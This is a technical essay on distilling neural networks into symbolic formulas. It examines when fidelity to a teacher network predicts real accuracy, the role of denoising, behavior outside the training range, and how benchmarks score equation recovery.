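Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, write about engineering simulations and use "fidelity" to mean a model's similarity to reality. Their sixth axiom is that the fidelity of a surrogate, a model that copies another model, is "strictly less than the fidelity of the model used to generate it". They argue that a surrogate learns from a finite sample of its source's inputs and outputs, so it cannot add information beyond that sample. They also argue that it makes errors between the sampled points and loses the physical structure of the original.

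A distilled formula can be more accurate than its teacher. The line 1.99x is much closer to the truth than the rippled teacher it came from, and Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter formula, which the next section covers, also outperformed its network on some data. A formula can also copy its teacher with no loss of accuracy if the teacher is exactly a straight line, since two points are then enough to reproduce it.

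The argument about information has two flaws. First, having less information does not necessarily mean making larger errors. Taylor and colleagues make this point themselves with a model that predicts coin tosses correctly only 20% of the time. It is more informative than one that is right half the time, because anyone who knows its record can predict the opposite. Second, a formula search adds an assumption that was not in the sample, that a short formula is likely to be right. This assumption removes errors when the true relationship is simple and creates them when it is complicated.

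Their experiment could not have contradicted the axiom, because no copy could have scored higher than the model it was trained on. They simulated a vehicle climbing slopes with different tyre models and chose one as the standard, with a perfect score of 1. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on that model's output, and the forest scored 0.380.

The copy scored low because its results for the steepest slope the vehicle could climb varied less than the source's, with a standard deviation of 0.328 instead of 0.847. The averages were almost the same, at 47.708 for the copy and 47.715 for the source. Some of the source's variation came from randomly generated bumps in the ground, which a random forest would tend to average out. If that explains the difference, the copy lost points for removing noise.

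### A linear copy of an insurance model

In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, described in the first section, the copy was clearly worse. R² against actual costs was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the direct linear model and 0.67 for the linear copy, whose fidelity was 0.92. Eshbaugh explains that the network's advantage is in the nonlinear part of what it learned, which the linear formula cannot capture, but this accounts for only part of the gap between the network and the copy.

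The rest follows from how least squares works. Call the direct linear model B, and suppose that Eshbaugh fitted and scored all the models on the same inputs. Least squares leaves B with errors that are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, because otherwise a better linear model would exist. The difference S − B is a linear function, so the formula's error splits into two parts with no cross term:

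E(S − y)² = E(B − y)² + E(S − B)²

A linear copy can therefore at best match the direct linear model on those inputs, which happens when S and B are the same.

S − B is also the best linear fit to the network's errors, T − y, because S is the best linear fit to T and B is the best linear fit to y. The mean square of a least-squares fit cannot exceed that of the thing it fits, so E(S − B)² is at most E(T − y)², which is 0.13 if the costs have a variance of 1. The formula's R² is therefore at least 0.78 − 0.13 = 0.65.

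The reported 0.67 is only just above this minimum. It means that E(S − B)² is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11, so 0.11 of the network's total squared error of 0.13, or about 85%, was a linear function of the inputs. The fall from 0.87 to 0.67 then has two causes:

- From 0.87 to 0.78, the linear form is to blame, because no linear formula could have done better.
- From 0.78 to 0.67, the formula copied linear errors that the network had made.

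The second cause is odd because a network trained to minimise squared error should not leave a large linear error, which is about the easiest kind to remove. Fitting a linear regression to the network's errors and subtracting the result would have raised its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is remarkably high for individual medical costs.

The fidelity of 0.92 makes the result look even stranger. The part of the costs that no linear function can express has a root-mean-square size of √0.22 = 0.469, and the nonlinear part of the network's error has a size of √0.02 = 0.141. By the triangle inequality, the nonlinear part of the network's output has a size of at least 0.328, which is 0.107 when squared. A fidelity of 0.92 means that this part makes up 8% of the variance of the network's outputs, so that variance must be at least 1.34 times the variance of the costs. A well-trained network's predictions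 vary less than the data, and here their variance should be about 0.87 times that of the costs. Rounding in the published scores could bring 1.34 down to about 1.0, but not to 0.87.

Either the network was badly trained, with predictions that exaggerated the effects of the inputs, or the scores don't all come from the same inputs. If Eshbaugh fitted the models on one set of people and scored them on another, the equations hold only approximately, and chance differences between the two sets could explain some of the gap. The experiment still shows that a formula can have a fidelity of 0.92 and be worse than a direct fit. It is weaker evidence that this will happen with a well-trained network, whose linear copy should be close to the direct linear model.

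An earlier version of the paper also reports that, on the concrete dataset, a linear formula could not capture about 36% of the variance in the network's outputs. This part seemed to contain nearly all of the network's improvement over the direct linear model. On the inputs used for fitting, a linear copy of the network cannot beat the direct linear model, so any improvement must come from what the copy leaves out.

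None of this applies to Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease trees, which outperformed trees grown directly from the data. A tree-building program chooses one question at a time and does not find the best possible tree, so a teacher that labels extra cases can help it find a better one. The same is true of a search for formulas.

### The same formula on richer and poorer areas

Eshbaugh's second experiment used the California Housing data. Eshbaugh trained the network and its linear copy only on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested both on that group, on the lowest 10% and on the highest 10%.

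| Test group | Fidelity | Network's error | Formula's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of incomes | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 | +0.128 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 | +0.199 |
| Highest 10% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 | −0.086 |

The errors are root mean squared errors against actual house prices. Fidelity was nearly the same in the middle and highest income groups, but the formula was much worse than the network in the middle group and better in the highest. The network's own error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927 at high incomes. For the formula to do better there, its predictions must have differed from the network's in the direction of the real prices on average, which the fidelity score could not have shown.

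Fidelity was also a poor guide to accuracy in the lowest-income group, where fidelity was by far the lowest but the formula's error against real prices was the smallest. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear at low incomes. The network's predictions may instead vary less there, which would lower R² even if the formula were no further from the network. Reporting the root-mean-square difference between formula and network would have distinguished between the two explanations.

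### Recovering equations through a neural ODE

In Eshbaugh's experiments, the teacher's errors made the formula worse. People usually argue for using a teacher anyway because a network that has averaged out the noise in the measurements might be a better source for a formula search than the measurements themselves. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta, 2026) compared the two sources directly. Its teacher was a *neural ODE*, which combines a network that predicts how fast a system is changing with a program that adds up those changes over time.

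They simulated bacteria adjusting to a sudden change in nutrients. Three quantities describe the bacteria: the level of free amino acids (ψ), the share of protein devoted to ribosomes (φ), and the share of new protein production allocated to ribosomes (χ). With g for the growth rate, the true equations are

- dψ/dt = 2.079 − 3.78φ − g − gψ
- dφ/dt = g(χ − φ)
- dχ/dt = 6(ψ/(ψ + 0.161) − χ)

They ran PySR on the simulated data, with and without 5% noise, and on trajectories from networks trained on each kind of data. They report these recoveries:

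| Equation | Clean data | Noisy data | Network trained on clean data | Network trained on noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids (ψ) | Yes | No | Approximately | Approximately |
| Ribosomes (φ) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allocation (χ) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All of these searches received the growth rate g as an input. When the inputs were only ψ, φ and χ, searches on clean data found only the equation for χ.

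On noisy data, searching the network's output instead of the data itself raised the number of equations recovered from one to two. Ioannou and colleagues conclude that the network acts as a denoiser. The earlier abstract of *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* described the search on the network's output as "only partial success".

On clean data, the network made the result worse. The four formulas for the amino-acid equation show how:

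| Source | Formula for dψ/dt |
|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.076 − 3.77φ − g − gψ |
| Noisy data | 1.410 − g |
| Network trained on clean data | 2.024 − 3.54φ − g − ψ |
| Network trained on noisy data | 2.006 − 3.67φ − g |

When fitted directly to clean data, PySR found the correct form, with constants within 0.3% of the true ones. When fitted to the network instead, it found −ψ in place of −gψ. The term gψ is small, averaging 0.045 in an equation whose constant is 2.079, so a modest error in the network was enough to hide it. When the network was trained on noisy data, the term disappeared, and the constant fell from 2.079 to 2.006, which partly compensated for the missing term. As an estimate of the biological constant, 2.006 is 3.5% too low.

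### How much of the gain came from the network

Two of the three results from the network trained on noisy data depended on knowing the true equation. PySR's highest-scoring formula for dψ/dt from the network's output was 1.403 − g, almost the same as the 1.410 − g it found directly from the noisy data. The better approximation, 2.006 − 3.67φ − g, was further along the Pareto front, and Ioannou and colleagues marked it as the formula that most resembled the true equation.

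The correct form of the ribosome equation, g(χ − φ), was also on the front, but the highest-scoring formula was essentially (1.133 + χ)(χ − φ). The allocation equation was the only one whose correct form scored highest, with 5.93 in place of 6 and 0.160 in place of 0.161. Someone studying real bacteria, with no true equations to compare with, would have got one correct formula out of three by choosing the highest-scoring ones.

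The allocation equation is a gain, since the direct search on noisy data missed it. But the network had two advantages that did not come from being a network.

The network was trained on data from more conditions than the direct search used. Ioannou and colleagues trained it on 12 different changes in nutrients, with 10 measurements an hour for the first two hours of each, or about 240 time points. The direct search had more time points, about 690, but they all came from a single change. The three quantities vary independently of one another across the 12 conditions, which makes it easier to learn what each one does.

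The direct search also had poor estimates of the rates of change. PySR needs dψ/dt as its target, and Ioannou and colleagues calculated it from differences between measurements close together in time. With ψ at about 0.03, noise of up to 5% has a standard deviation of about 0.0009. The difference between two measurements has √2 times as much noise, and dividing by the 0.02 hours between them gives noise of about 0.06 in the rate, nearly as large as the typical real rate of about 0.07. The PySR outputs are consistent with this estimate. The best constant left a mean squared error of 0.0102 on the noisy data and 0.0045 on the network's smoother output, so more than half of the variation in the noisy target was probably noise.

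A much simpler remedy would have been to take the difference between measurements 0.2 hours apart instead of 0.02, which would have cut the noise in the rate by a factor of ten but blurred quick changes. Fitting a smooth curve through nearby points would also have worked. Ioannou and colleagues acknowledge that a more robust method for estimating the rates could improve their results, but they did not test one. The study therefore shows that smoothing helps, but not that it has to come from a neural network.

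### What denoising can and cannot do

If the form of the equation is already known, a teacher has little to offer. Suppose 1,000 measurements have noise with a variance of 0.04. For a model that is linear in its constants and can represent the truth, the average squared error after least-squares fitting is

(number of constants × noise variance) / number of measurements

A straight line fitted directly to the data has two constants, so its error is 2 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.00008. A network about as flexible as a model with 100 constants would have an error of 0.004. That is a tenth of the error in the raw measurements, which is why the network's outputs look so clean, but it is 50 times the error of the direct fit. Fitting a line to those outputs would average the errors again and, at best, bring the error back down to 0.00008, because the direct fit had already removed as much noise as the data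 allow.

Sampling the teacher more densely doesn't add evidence about the system it models. If the network was trained on 1,000 measurements, a formula fitted to 10,000 of its outputs is still based on only those 1,000 measurements.

Denoising could be more useful while the form is still unknown, because noise can mislead the search. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) tested several programs on data with added noise of up to 10% of the typical size of the output. PySR's rate of recovering the true expression dropped sharply with any noise and approached zero. The paper suggests that PySR starts to fit the noise because it uses fitting error to guide its search. The experiment was designed to promote a rival search method, and it did not test whether smoothing the data first would help. A teacher also replaces noise with errors of its own, and a search guided by fitting error can fit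 those too.

*UNIDE* (Xie, 2026) tested the remedy with better controls. The task was to identify the terms in an equation that describes how a quantity, such as temperature, changes over space and time. The method first cleans the measurements with a neural denoiser, which learns to predict hidden points from their neighbours and never sees clean data. A second network then chooses the terms from a list of candidates, and least squares finds their coefficients.

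At a noise level of 80%, meaning noise with a standard deviation 0.8 times that of the signal, the method found exactly the right terms in 92% of 900 tests. The best of three standard methods managed about 1%. But those methods worked on the raw measurements. Xie therefore also gave a standard method, sparse regression, the same denoiser and then the same procedure for pruning unneeded terms. The table gives the share of tests in which each version found exactly the right terms:

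| Method | 10% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression on raw data | 48.4% | 1.0% |
| With the neural denoiser | 50.4% | 48.4% |
| With the denoiser and pruning | 78.7% | 83.4% |
| Full method | 96.0% | 92.4% |

The denoiser made a very large difference at 80% noise. At 10% noise it added two percentage points, and the average error in the coefficients rose from 8.2% to 9.1%. Pruning, which needs no network, added 28 points. The denoiser added 0.3 points on systems with larger coefficients than any in the training data, also at 10% noise.

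The denoiser probably made so little difference at 10% because the sparse regression already smooths the data. It uses the *weak form* of the equation, obtained by multiplying both sides by a smooth function and integrating over a small region of space and time. Integration by parts then moves most of the derivatives from the noisy data to the smooth function, so the method avoids most of the differencing that caused trouble in the bacteria study. The integral also averages out most of the noise.

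Equal treatment also shrinks the full method's advantage at 80% noise, from 92% against 1% to 92% against 83%. Even this comparison is limited, because the denoiser learned from 1,200 examples of the same six families of equations that appeared in the tests. A researcher with a single noisy recording of an unfamiliar system would have no such training set.

Kumar and Sumitra (2026), in *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, describe a network that smooths the data, followed by LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They report lower errors than sparse regression without the network and credit the smoothing. But in their printed equation and their code, LASSO fits the original measurements, y, and does not use the network's outputs. As written, the method would give the same formula without the network, so the comparison does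 not test whether smoothing helps. Any advantage over plain sparse regression would have to come from something else, such as the tuning of the LASSO penalty.

One of the paper's example results also doesn't match the method it describes. The paper reports recovering x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x almost exactly for a problem with one input. But its list of single-input terms includes x, x² and x³ and nothing with x⁴ or x⁵, and its product terms require two different inputs. The program that produced the results may differ from the one described. Testing the claim would require fitting LASSO once to y and once to the network's outputs, with the same terms and tuning, and comparing the two formulas on new data.

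### Building a fair direct baseline

A direct baseline is fair only if the teacher is the sole difference between the two procedures. In practice that means running the same search on three sets of targets:

1. the original measurements;
2. the measurements after simple smoothing, such as a moving average or a fitted curve;
3. the teacher's outputs at the same inputs.

If the second search does as well as the third, the benefit came from smoothing, and the researcher can skip the network. If the third does better, the network added something beyond smoothing. A fourth search, on teacher outputs at additional inputs, would show whether labeling new points with the teacher helps.

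Each search should have the same operators, complexity limit, selection rule, number of random seeds and computing time. Behmer and colleagues got slope errors of 11% to 65% from different seeds, so one lucky run could easily decide a comparison. The direct search should also have access to all the data that trained the teacher, including every experimental condition. If a step such as pruning terms or refitting constants improves one pipeline, the others should include it too.

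The researcher should then score all the formulas on held-out measurements. Fidelity is unsuitable for this comparison because it favours the formula that was fitted to the teacher. In the insurance example, the direct linear model predicted the costs better than the distilled formula, but it would have had lower fidelity, because the distilled formula is by definition the linear function closest to the network.

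## Using the formula on inputs it was not fitted to

A fidelity score applies only to the distribution of inputs it was measured on. Scoring a formula on fresh inputs from that distribution guards against overfitting, but it doesn't show how closely the formula matches the network when the distribution changes. The distribution can change when, for example, patients are older than anyone in the training data, or two quantities stop rising together.

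### Beyond the range of the data

Suppose the teacher computes sin(x), and a researcher samples it for x between −1 and 1. A search limited to addition and multiplication could return S(x) = x − x³/6, which fits almost perfectly on that range. At x = 2π, however, the teacher gives 0 and the formula gives 6.28 − 41.34 = −35.06. Here is the same formula scored on wider and wider ranges:

| Range of x | Largest error | R² |
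|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.008 | 0.99998 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.24 | 0.991 |
| −3 to 3 | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| −2π to 2π | 35.06 | −289 |

Allowing sines in the search would solve the problem here, but only because this teacher computes a sine everywhere, which real networks don't. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on sin(x) for x between −π and π. Within that range, its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the sine. Between π and 3π the error was 156%, because the network's output levelled off instead of oscillating. The formula sin(x) would match this network very closely inside the training range and very poorly outside it, even though it is the true function in both.

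They also trained a network on a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine over the training range but diverges sharply from it beyond that range. Between π and 3π, this network's error relative to the sine was 154%, almost the same as the earlier network's. A network's behavior outside its training data may therefore depend more on its architecture and training than on the function it learned.

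Measurements from inside the range may not settle which formula continues correctly either. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit for two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference over the range is ε, given n measurements with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever test a researcher uses, there is at least one candidate that the test correctly identifies with a probability of no more than

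Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For sin(x) and x − x³/6 between −1 and 1, ε is 0.0025. With 1,000 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Just 20 measurements spread between 1 and 2, where the candidates differ by about 0.1, would identify the right one about 99% of the time.

The teacher's outputs contain no noise, so a researcher can easily tell which of the two formulas matches the teacher better. But the teacher was trained on noisy measurements. If those measurements were not enough to determine how the function behaves beyond their range, the teacher's outputs there are not evidence of that behavior.

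### New combinations of familiar values

A formula can also fail when every input stays within its usual range. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The teacher computes T = x₁, but the search picks the wrong input and returns S = 0.99x₂, the best fit that uses x₂ alone. The mean squared error is

E(x₁ − 0.99x₂)² = 1 − 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99² = 0.02

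so fidelity is 0.98. If the inputs start to vary independently, the middle term becomes zero, the error rises to 1.98, and fidelity falls to −0.98. A smaller change already does a lot of damage. At a correlation of 0.9, fidelity is 0.80, and at 0.5 it is 0.01.

Checking each input's range separately would not catch this. At the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, each input has an ordinary value, but the difference x₁ − x₂ is 2. That difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.14, so 2 is 14 standard deviations from its mean.

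A researcher with only measured data may have no way to separate the two inputs, but one with a teacher can easily draw x₁ and x₂ independently, run the teacher on them, and repeat the search. The new formula will use x₁. This is worth doing if the correlation might no longer hold when the formula is used. If the correlation must always hold, as with a person's height in centimetres and in inches, the extra samples only make the search fit combinations that never occur.

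### Formulas that extrapolate better than their teachers

Some researchers hope that a formula will handle new inputs better than the network it came from. Cranmer and colleagues argue that mathematics describes the physical world well, so a preference for short expressions is a useful assumption about unseen data. A formula may also do better because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces and continues in straight lines beyond its data, whereas a formula with the right form can continue along the right curve.

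They tested the idea on dark matter, using the graph-network method described earlier. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict the *overdensity* δ around each halo from its own properties and those of its neighbours. Overdensity is the excess of matter relative to the average, so δ = 1 means twice the average density. The data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos. The distilled formula was

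δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here Mᵢ is the halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is its distance from neighbour j, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Each neighbour's contribution depends on its mass and decreases with distance. The formula's average absolute error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula with three constants.

For the extrapolation test, Cranmer and colleagues withheld every halo with δ above 1, which was 20% of the data. They trained a new network on the rest, distilled it, and got a formula of the same form. These are the average absolute errors:

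| | Training halos (δ up to 1) | Withheld halos (δ above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network's error more than doubled on the withheld halos, while the formula's error rose by 10%. Recovering the same form of the formula without the densest fifth of the data is also a good sign.

Cranmer and colleagues refitted the formula's constants to the data on the training halos, so the formula is not a pure copy of the network. They also compared it only with the network. Testing the hand-designed formula on the same withheld halos would have shown whether distillation helped or whether any short formula would have done as well. They chose which halos to withhold by the output, not the inputs, so no training target was above 1, which may have made the test especially hard for the network. The result comes from one dataset split one way, so it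 shows that a formula can extrapolate better than the network it was distilled from, but not that formulas usually do.

### Distilling a chaotic system

Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Its three equations are

- dz₁/dt = 10(z₂ − z₁)
- dz₂/dt = z₁(28 − z₃) − z₂
- dz₃/dt = z₁z₂ − 2.7z₃

They simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps and turned its three variables into ten with a random linear map, to imitate an experiment that records more channels than necessary. Their model first compresses the ten values to three with a linear encoder. A small ReLU network then predicts how fast those three values are changing, and a linear decoder converts the three predicted rates back to ten. They trained the model on the first half of the trajectory, then replaced the ReLU network with three formulas, one for each of its outputs.

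They also tried fine-tuning, which meant training the encoder and decoder for another 200 passes through the data while keeping the formulas fixed. The mean squared errors in the predicted rates of change were:

| Model | First half (training) | Second half (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.22 | 8.18 |
| Formulas | 15.52 | 15.65 |
| Formulas after fine-tuning | 12.51 | 12.66 |

All three models fit well relative to the rates' variance of about 8,630, but the formulas have nearly twice the network's error. Fine-tuning recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost on the test half.

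Tan and colleagues then ran all three models on 200 new trajectories with random starting points. On average, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its one trajectory. The usual check for overfitting showed no sign of this, since the network did equally well on both halves of that long trajectory. But the two halves covered much the same region, and new starting points can lie outside it.

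The choice of operators probably helped too. The search could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so every candidate was a polynomial, like the Lorenz equations. The formulas are not exactly the Lorenz equations in other coordinates, because two of them contain small third-degree terms, such as −0.01x₁x₂², which a linear change of coordinates can't produce. A formula can therefore extrapolate better than the network it was fitted to without being exactly right. But the researchers trained only one network on one trajectory, and training it on several might have removed most of its disadvantage.

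Fine-tuning also changed what the formulas describe. Their symbols and constants stayed the same, but x₀, x₁ and x₂ are outputs of the encoder, which had changed.

A polynomial form can also make extrapolation worse. In their sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues fitted a sparse sum of terms directly to sin(x), giving the method only the raw input x. Its error was 0.0% between −π and π but more than 9,999% between π and 3π, where the network's error was 156%. Short formulas extrapolate well when their form is close to the true function's, and no score from inside the fitted range can guarantee that it is.

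### A better prediction but a worse copy

If a formula is more accurate than its network on new inputs, their predictions must differ there. In the dark-matter test, the network's average error on the withheld halos was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089, so their predictions must have differed by at least 0.142 − 0.089 = 0.053 on average. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.018 on the training halos. The formula's predictions must also have differed from the network's at high incomes in Eshbaugh's housing test.

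The disagreement helps an astronomer who wants to know the density around a halo. But someone might have distilled the network to learn how it will behave, perhaps because other software depends on its predictions. The formula would then hide the fact that the network predicts dense halos badly. If the formula generalises better than the network, that shows it is more accurate, but it is also evidence that the formula is not faithful to the network.

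Measuring fidelity on new inputs means comparing the formula's outputs with the teacher's on those inputs. Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) did this in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*. They trained networks on experimental snapshots of 64 atoms in a grid, each in one of two states. One network predicted a laser setting from a snapshot. It first reduced the snapshot to a few averages over neighbouring atoms, and a small second network turned those averages into a prediction. They used PySR to find a formula that copies the second network.

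Then they made three families of artificial snapshots unlike the training data: paramagnetic (no overall order), ferromagnetic (atoms aligned) and antiferromagnetic (neighbours opposed). Each family came from one fixed pattern, with four atoms flipped at random. The original network could label all of these, so no new experiment was necessary. The table gives the R² between the network and three formulas from the same Pareto front:

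| Formula | Ordinary snapshots | Paramagnetic | Ferromagnetic | Antiferromagnetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.82 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −0.62 |
| Middle | 0.91 | −7.1 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| Longest | 0.92 | −6.3 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The negative scores may exaggerate the failure, because the network's output may hardly vary among the very similar snapshots within a family. Root-mean-square errors would have shown whether they do. But the shortest formula got more than the scale wrong. On ferromagnetic snapshots, it ranked the predictions in nearly the reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the middle formula reached +0.90.

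A second network classified snapshots as coming from before or after a transition. One formula had a fidelity of 0.50 on ordinary snapshots and 0.84 on ferromagnetic ones, while another had 0.99 and 0.56. Someone who needed a formula for ferromagnetic snapshots would have picked the worse one by comparing fidelity on ordinary snapshots.

Cybiński and colleagues had more success when they fitted only the boundary between the two classes instead of the network's full output. This simpler copy agreed with the network's classifications on every artificial snapshot. The test was also easier, because the classifier applied one threshold to a single averaged quantity. A copy with roughly the right threshold can misclassify only cases close to it.

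### Simplified copies of transformers

The same problem affects other kinds of simplified model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early controlled demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict which type of bracket closes next, the network had to find the matching opening bracket.

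One study simplified a network's attention, the part that finds the matching bracket in a sequence. One method kept only the four directions in which the network's internal values varied most over 1,000 training sequences. On sequences with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone studying the simplified version would have concluded that the original generalises worse than it does.

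Another simplification led to the opposite mistake, an overestimate of how well the original would generalise. Attention normally takes a weighted average over earlier brackets, and the researchers replaced this average with the single bracket that had the highest weight. The copy matched the original except on sequences with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the copy was slightly more accurate.

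Friedman and colleagues suggest that the first method keeps the features that vary most in the sample and loses weaker ones that matter outside it. A formula search has the same tendency, so it can leave out a term that is small in the sample but large outside it.

They also trained networks on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified networks again agreed less with the originals on the unfamiliar languages. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, so a change in the inputs doesn't always reduce fidelity, and each change has to be tested.

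Later work shows that networks can agree on ordinary inputs and still follow different rules on others. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify bracket sequences. Checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the right answer on all the training data, and so did checking that the brackets nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary sequences. On sequences like ")(", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong, some networks followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few went by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on ordinary sequences.

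A formula for the counting rule would have near-perfect fidelity to all 270 networks on ordinary inputs but would be wrong about many of them on the new ones. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on ordinary sequences, so a network's internal values can contain clues that its outputs don't. Running the network on a few sequences like ")(" is a more direct test, but someone has to think of trying them.

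Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied tools that approximate a network's internal values as sums of a few learned features. When they gradually changed the inputs to a small test network, the approximation error grew with the size of the change. Adjusting the features to the network's internal values on the new inputs kept the error almost constant. A similar adjustment for the language model GPT-2 used about 2,000 sets of internal values and took half a second. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, it reduced the approximation's effect on the model's prediction loss from 0.047 to 0.001.

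If the formula needs to work in a new region of inputs, the researcher can sample the teacher network there and run the symbolic search again. This restores the formula's fidelity to the teacher, but the teacher itself may still be wrong on inputs that were not in its training data.

### Finding and stating the range of validity

A researcher can measure fidelity outside the original distribution before anyone relies on the formula there:

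1. *List the changes that could happen in use.* An input may go beyond its old range, a correlation may break, or a rare group may become common. Choose the regions before looking at any scores.
2. *Sample each region separately.* *SURFACEBENCH* (2025), a set of tests for programs that search for formulas, fits them on inputs from −5 to 5 and tests them only on −10 to −5 and 5 to 10. Mixing the two sets would let good results in the middle hide bad ones at the edges.
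3. *Break the correlations on purpose.* Draw correlated inputs independently, but leave out combinations that are physically impossible.
4. *Score the formula against the teacher in each region.* Report the same measures as for ordinary inputs. In *SURFACEBENCH*, the worst gaps often grew more than the average gaps outside the fitted range, which suggests that many formulas failed in particular places and not everywhere at once.
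5. *Widen each region until the error exceeds what the job allows.* The edge of the range of validity is where that happens.
6. *Score both models against measurements from the region, if there are any.* Without measurements, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is the formula's mistake or the teacher's.

A formula's range of validity depends on how much error is tolerated. The formula x − x³/6 stays within 0.01 of the original network for x between −1.04 and 1.04, and within 0.1 for x between −1.66 and 1.66. With several inputs, a statement of the range also has to cover how they vary together. For the formula 0.99x₂, the statement could give a fidelity of 0.98 for x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2 with a correlation of 0.99, and rule out using the formula when x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.4. Software that runs the formula can check these limits for every input and call the original network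 when an input falls outside them.

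## Reading the formula as a law of the world

A law is a claim about the form of a relationship, for example, that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Matching values are weak evidence for a form, because different forms can agree closely over a limited range, as sin(x) and x − x³/6 do near zero.

Two formulas for gravity can agree closely over the range of the training data and differ widely outside it. Mars's distance from the Sun varies by a factor of about 1.2 over an orbit. If r is that distance divided by its smallest value, the Sun's pull is proportional to 1/r². The exponential e^(−1.823(r − 1)) equals 1/r² at r = 1 and r = 1.2, stays within 0.9% of it in between, and has an R² of 0.997 against it. Distilling a network trained only on Mars could produce either formula. At Jupiter's distance, where r is about 3.8, 1/r² is 0.069 and the exponential is 0.006.

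Designers of tests for search programs can create this problem by accident. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, point out that data from a narrow range cannot distinguish the Lorentz transformation of special relativity from the older Galilean one. The positions they give differ by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the speed and c the speed of light. At 300 metres per second, this factor exceeds 1 by 5 × 10⁻¹³. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, it is only 1.005.

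### Scoring recovery when the truth is known

If researchers generated the data themselves, they can compare a formula with the true one directly. Matsubara and colleagues ran eight search programs, without teacher networks, on 120 physics formulas, most of them from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. They used three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the share of problems on which the formula's R² is above 0.999.
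- *Solution rate* is the share on which the formula is algebraically equivalent to the true one, ignoring an added constant or a constant factor.
- *Normalised edit distance* compares the two expression trees. It is the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other, divided by the number of nodes in the true tree and capped at 1.

They also made a second version of each dataset with one to three *dummy variables*, which are random numbers that have nothing to do with the output. These are the results for PySR and for uDSR, a program that combines a neural network with other search methods:

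| Problems | uDSR, R² above 0.999 | uDSR, true formula | PySR, R² above 0.999 | PySR, true formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| Medium | 75% | 18% | 45% | 30% |
| Hard | 20% | 4% | 38% | 4% |
| Easy, with dummies | 53% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium, with dummies | 38% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Hard, with dummies | 12% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

On the easy problems, uDSR fitted all 30 datasets almost perfectly but found the true formula for only 15. On the hard ones, PySR fitted 19 of 50 and found the true formula for 2.

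The solution rate is too lenient because it would accept m₁m₂/r² + 5 as the law of gravity, although the force in that formula never falls to zero however far apart the bodies are. It is also too strict, since a formula with one wrong term scores the same as one that is wrong throughout.

Edit distance gives partial credit. The law of friction, μN, has three nodes. If a search returns μN + a, where a is the contact area, the two extra nodes give a distance of 0.67. The same two nodes added to a true formula of 20 nodes would give 0.10. A small distance also doesn't mean similar values, since x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ differ by one renamed node. Matsubara and colleagues replace constants with a single symbol before comparing trees, to score the form rather than the coefficients. If their program also does this to exponents, m₁m₂/r² and m₁m₂/r³ have a distance of zero.

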